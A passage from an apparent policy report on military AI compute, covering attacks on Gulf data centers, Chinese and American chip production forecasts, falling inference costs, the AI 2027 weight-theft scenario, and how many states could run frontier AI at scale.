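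Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they attacked Amazon because it supported the American military. It is doubtful that the attacks hurt the American military. An article from Georgia Tech says it is unclear whether American forces used the attacked sites, and suggests that Iran may have wanted to punish the Emirates for their ties to the United States. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* adds that such attacks use up air defense missiles and impose economic costs.

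A data center is easy to find and hard to protect. The Lowy Institute lists cooling units, generators and turbines among the exposed parts, and an attacker who disables these can stop the chips without destroying them. Costs also favor the attacker. Ten thousand H200s at $38,000 each are worth $380 million, while Stanley puts the price of an attack drone at $20,000 and notes that the missile to stop it can cost millions.

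American government lawyers argued that shutting down the gas turbines that supply power to Colossus 2 would threaten military operations, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. gov't asks court to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against Elon Musk's xAI*. They wanted the court to dismiss the pollution lawsuit, so they may have overstated the danger. Colossus 2 has roughly 1.2 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's comparison with Horinger. Losing it would reduce an American stock of 14 million by about 9%, from 7.8 times the stock inside China to about 7.1 times. An enemy would have to disable more than ten sites of that size to bring the two countries level, and most of them are far from any enemy's drones.

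Losing data centers matters much more if the armed forces can use only a few approved sites. An enemy could then cut off military AI by destroying those sites, even if nearly all of the country's AI compute survived. Data centers abroad are also more exposed than those at home, and the United States and its companies had been counting on the Gulf states for some of their growth. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) describes the continuing outages as a test of the region's multibillion-dollar plans.

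A large stock of chips also helps a military recover from the loss of a data center. If a copy of the weights exists elsewhere, the military can load it onto spare chips at another site, much as AWS's customers moved to other regions. A state that loses its only large data center cannot do this. A military can also reduce the risk by spreading its copies over many small machines, though this is less efficient. The Pentagon's planned containers take this approach. Stanley says they will be easy to move and replace, and able to work while disconnected from any network.

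## Forecasts of how many states could run frontier AI at scale

Many governments could afford the 500 to 25,000 data center chips that Maven needed on its busiest day. Whether large-scale military AI stays limited to a few states depends on two opposing trends. Analysts expect the United States and its partners to keep making far more AI chips than China, which would preserve the concentration described in premise 3. But each chip also does more work every year, so more states can run a given amount of AI work.

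### Huawei's memory problem

In *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much faster, so the gap in computing power is wider. Huawei's chips will have the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, and Nvidia's will have that of 23 million. Huawei's total is less than 4% of Nvidia's, and would be only 6% even at the top of Epoch AI's range for Huawei and the bottom of its range for Nvidia.

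China's tightest limit is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The Chinese manufacturer SMIC can make logic dies, the part of a chip that does the calculating, although it fits only half as many transistors into each square millimeter as Taiwan's TSMC. But CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has only begun to produce HBM in quantity, and Epoch AI expects the foreign HBM that Chinese companies stockpiled in 2024 to run out in 2026.

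Only 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips will contain Chinese HBM, and another 510,000 will use stockpiled or smuggled HBM. The remaining 750,000 will be Ascend 950PRs, which probably use a slower type of memory common in phones and laptops. Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill, where slow memory does less harm, and saves its HBM mainly for chips that handle decode.

With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output would be about 1% of Nvidia's in 2028. This does not mean that its share will fall from 4% to 1%, because the 4% includes foreign HBM and the 950PR. Counting only chips with Chinese HBM, Huawei's share is about 0.5% in 2026 and doubles by 2028. Epoch AI breaks the gap into two parts:

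gap in computing power = gap in usable HBM × gap in computing power per gigabyte of HBM

The gap in computing power is the gap in memory multiplied by the gap in calculation per gigabyte. It is about 200-fold in 2026 (73 × 2.7) and about 100-fold in 2028 (11 × 9). China makes up most of its memory shortage over those two years, but Nvidia's lead in calculation per gigabyte grows. The gap in memory bandwidth, which matters more for decode, narrows from 71-fold to 32-fold.

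Other Chinese companies also make AI chips. Huawei's rival Cambricon aims to make 500,000 in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, but it needs the same SMIC wafers and scarce HBM as Huawei. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 65% of CXMT's HBM in 2028. If other Chinese companies used the rest as well as Huawei, China's total output would be about 1.5% of Nvidia's.

*China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, reached a similar result from published product plans and estimates of chip production. In its central case, Huawei produces under 3% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 1% in 2027. Doubling Huawei's assumed production raises these figures only to 4% and 2%.

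SemiAnalysis was more optimistic about Chinese factories. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) calculated that SMIC could make enough logic dies for more than 5 million Ascend 910Cs in 2026, equivalent to about 3.8 million H100e, or 17% of Epoch AI's figure for Nvidia. But they expected CXMT to supply enough HBM for only 250,000 to 300,000 chips, so their forecast for finished chips was lower than Epoch AI's. They also considered slower memory unsuitable for large-scale inference, yet Huawei now plans to use it in half of its chips. If the 950PR works well, a shortage of HBM will limit China's inference less than they predicted.

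These forecasts assume that Washington keeps restricting exports of memory and chipmaking machines. They also depend on how many American chips Beijing lets in. McGuire calculated that importing 3 million H200s would give China more computing power in 2026 than its own chipmakers could produce in a year until at least 2028. He thought China's refusal of the weaker H20 was almost certainly a bargaining tactic, but after Washington licensed H200 exports, Beijing kept most of those chips out too.

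The American lead in total chips will probably widen. If 72% of Nvidia's 2026 output goes to the United States, in line with the American share since 2022, the American stock will grow from 14 million H100e to about 31 million. Huawei's whole output would raise the stock inside China from 1.8 million to 2.7 million. The American stock would then be more than eleven times the Chinese stock, up from under eight times. This rough estimate leaves out Google's chips, other Chinese designers, imports and smuggling.

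### How falling costs offset a shortage of chips

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Some costs have fallen much faster. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months.

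Suppose that each chip can do 13 times as much work of the same standard after a year. A country whose rival has g times as many chips can then match the rival's present output after t years:

t = ln g ÷ ln r

Here r is the factor by which cost falls each year. The United States has 72% of recent AI computing power and China has 10%, so g is 7.2. If r is 13, t is 1.974 ÷ 2.565 = 0.77 years, or about nine months. China could then translate as many messages or watch as many sensor feeds as the United States can now, without adding chips.

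The table shows how long China and two smaller states would take at different rates of decline.

| Yearly fall in cost | China (10% of world computing power) | A state with 1% | A state with 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 15 months | 32 months | 49 months |
| 13-fold | 9 months | 20 months | 31 months |
| 40-fold | 6 months | 14 months | 21 months |

The lower rate comes from *The Price of Progress* (2025), which estimates a five- to tenfold fall each year. The highest is Epoch AI's earlier figure for matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions. Across other tests and levels of performance, the same Epoch study found rates from 9-fold to 900-fold. Because the formula takes the logarithm of the chip gap, the delay grows more slowly than the gap. If the American lead grew to eleven to one, China would need about two months longer.

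Nine months is probably also too short because part of the fall in cost comes from cheaper hardware, which doesn't help a country do more with the chips it already owns. Dean assumes that a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing power each year. Removing that effect leaves roughly a ninefold gain and lengthens China's wait to almost eleven months.

The other reason is that much of the saving comes from new models that match an older model's score with less computation. A state that steals one set of weights and never gets another misses those savings. Open-weight releases can provide newer models, but Mozilla estimates that open models trail closed ones by about four months, which would extend the original nine months to thirteen. A steady supply of open models therefore does more than a single leak to help states run AI at high volume.

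Efficiency gains leave the 7.2-fold ratio unchanged, and the United States, which leads, is also adding chips quickly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. The capacity index also covers memory and the links between chips. Shipments of Google's TPU chips reached 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than twice what Epoch AI expects from Huawei in the whole year.

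This growth matters in direct contests such as network defense, but not to an army that can already watch all its feeds.

### The theft in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes what might happen if a state with too few chips stole the leader's model weights. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought 2027 was the most likely single year for artificial general intelligence, but their median dates were somewhat later.

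In the scenario, China has about an eighth of the world's AI computing power in mid-2026. In February 2027 its agents steal Agent-2, the best model of a fictional American company called OpenBrain. They take about 100 gigabytes from each of roughly 25 servers and finish in under two hours.

China wants Agent-2 mainly to speed up AI research. The model triples the pace at which OpenBrain improves its algorithms, and DeepCent, the Chinese national project, hopes for a similar gain. By August DeepCent has trained the stolen model further but still progresses at half OpenBrain's pace, "mainly due to the compute deficit". It has 10% of the world's computing power, compared with OpenBrain's 20%. Russia also tries to steal Agent-2 but fails. Its spies obtain some of the American companies' algorithms, but these are of little use to a country without a major AI project.

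The scenario supports premise 4 only for AI research, where people and models need chips to test their ideas. Its slower pace is based on judgment, not measurement. Its most clearly military example is a volume task in which thousands of copies of Agent-2 search for software flaws faster than defenders can respond. At Epoch AI's rate of 15 digital workers per H100e, 5,000 copies would need about 330 H100e. If Agent-2 took a hundred times as much computing power, they would need about 33,000 H100e, less than 2% of the chips now inside China. The theft could therefore give China a serious cyber weapon even while its research lagged.

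Later estimates are close to the scenario's figures for chips, most of which come from Dean's supplement.

| Quantity | Forecast | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| World stock at the end of 2025 | 18 million H100e | about 20 million sold |
| American share | 70% in August 2027 | 72% of computing power added since 2022 |
| Chinese share, including rented chips abroad | 12% to 14% | 14% |
| Leading company's share in late 2025 | 9% | 8.5% (OpenAI) |

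The world total is uncertain, and The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported a lower figure in January 2026. China's share depends on what the estimate includes. Dean assumed that Chinese users had about half of the chips owned outside the United States and China, many of them in Malaysia and Singapore. If rented chips are excluded, China's share is 9% or 10%, and the American rule of November 2026 may push its overall share toward that figure.

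The scenario was less accurate about central control. In it, almost half of China's AI computing power serves one collective by mid-2026, and 40% of the country's total is at a single site by February 2027. But ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent were still buying chips for themselves in 2026. Horinger had less than 5% of the chips inside China in August, and Epoch AI projects that it will reach only 141,000 H100e by early 2028.

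### Counting the capable states

The number of states that could run frontier AI at scale depends on what they need it to do. The counts below were derived for this report rather than taken from a published forecast, and each depends on a threshold that another analyst might set differently.

**If one-off tasks are enough, every state could run frontier AI.** About twenty H100s can hold Kimi K3 in memory, and any of the 193 UN members could buy or rent that many. Smugglers could supply them even to Iran or North Korea. Many tasks may need less, since Epoch AI found that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. But a project the size of OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes might need 5,000 H100e, which would cost about $100 million at Dean's figure for 2026. That would exclude the poorest states but few middle powers.

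**If a fixed amount of volume work is enough, about six states qualify, and the number could rise quickly.** Suppose an army needs 45 times Maven's peak use, or about 22,500 H100e at OpenAI's efficiency. If it can claim a tenth of the country's chips, the country needs 225,000 H100e.

The United States and China are both above the threshold. All other countries together have about 3.6 million H100e, so at most sixteen of them could reach it, and only if they held equal amounts. If thirty countries instead held these chips unevenly, with the second-largest stock half the size of the largest, the third a third of the size, and so on, only four would qualify, the fourth just barely. That would make six countries, including the United States and China. If costs then fell 13-fold in a year, the threshold would drop to about 17,000 H100e and all thirty would qualify without buying more chips. If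 costs fell fivefold, about twenty would.

Malaysia and Singapore are probably among the four, given how much computing power Dean attributes to them. The United Arab Emirates comes close. Washington planned to sell it 35,000 Nvidia chips, which McGuire equates with half of Huawei's 2025 output, or about 150,000 H100e. If all the chips arrived, the Emirates would reach the threshold after about two months of falling costs.

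Europe hosts about 5% of the world's AI computing power, or a million H100e, so it would qualify if it acted as a single state. Britain, France, Germany, Japan and India would probably each qualify within a year. Russia and Iran would probably take longer because they cannot legally import advanced American chips. A country with 5,000 H100e would need about 18 months to qualify.

**If a state needs rough parity with the leader, only one or two states qualify.** If parity means having at least half as many chips as the leader, only the United States qualifies. China has about a seventh as many, and all other countries together have a quarter as many. A threshold of one-tenth would admit China but not a united Europe, and China would fall below it if the American lead over China grew to eleven to one. Falling costs don't change the count because they help the leader equally. In *Fighting Hubris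 in AI Strategy*, Rhodium Group expects middle powers to struggle in some areas to make credible bids for technological independence.

| What is enough | Threshold | Count | In | Out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off tasks | about 20 H100s | 193 | All UN members | None |
| Volume tasks at a fixed level | 225,000 H100e nationally | about 6, perhaps 20 to 30 within a year | United States, China, probably Malaysia and Singapore | Russia, Iran, North Korea and most small states |
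| Rough parity | Half the leader's chips | 1 | United States | China and all others |

The last count compares whole countries, but in *AI 2027* DeepCent competes with one American company, OpenBrain. DeepCent has 10% of the world's computing power, half of OpenBrain's 20%, which would pass the test for parity. The American government in the scenario prepares a plan to take over other companies' data centers and raise OpenBrain's share to 50%. Parity therefore depends partly on how much of its country's computing power each government can direct to one purpose.

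### Hosting and control

A country with a data center on its territory does not necessarily decide what runs there. The chips often belong to a foreign company, which may rent them to another company. Epoch AI estimates that Google alone owns about 5 million H100 equivalents, more than the total outside the United States and China.

Control of a data center in Malaysia might be divided among four parties. A Chinese customer chooses which model to run and what to use it for. The owner can end the contract, the Malaysian government can cut off the electricity or seize the building, and the US government can refuse to license replacement chips. In December 2025 McGuire found no evidence that any Chinese company owned and operated a large AI cluster outside China, so China's use of chips abroad depends on the consent of others.

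A host government that seized a data center could run an open-weight model such as Kimi K3 on its machines if it had engineers who could operate the site. It would probably lose foreign customers and future chip supplies. Few governments would accept those losses in peacetime, but one fighting for survival might. If Malaysia and Singapore would not seize foreign companies' chips, the number of states that could run volume tasks falls from six to four.
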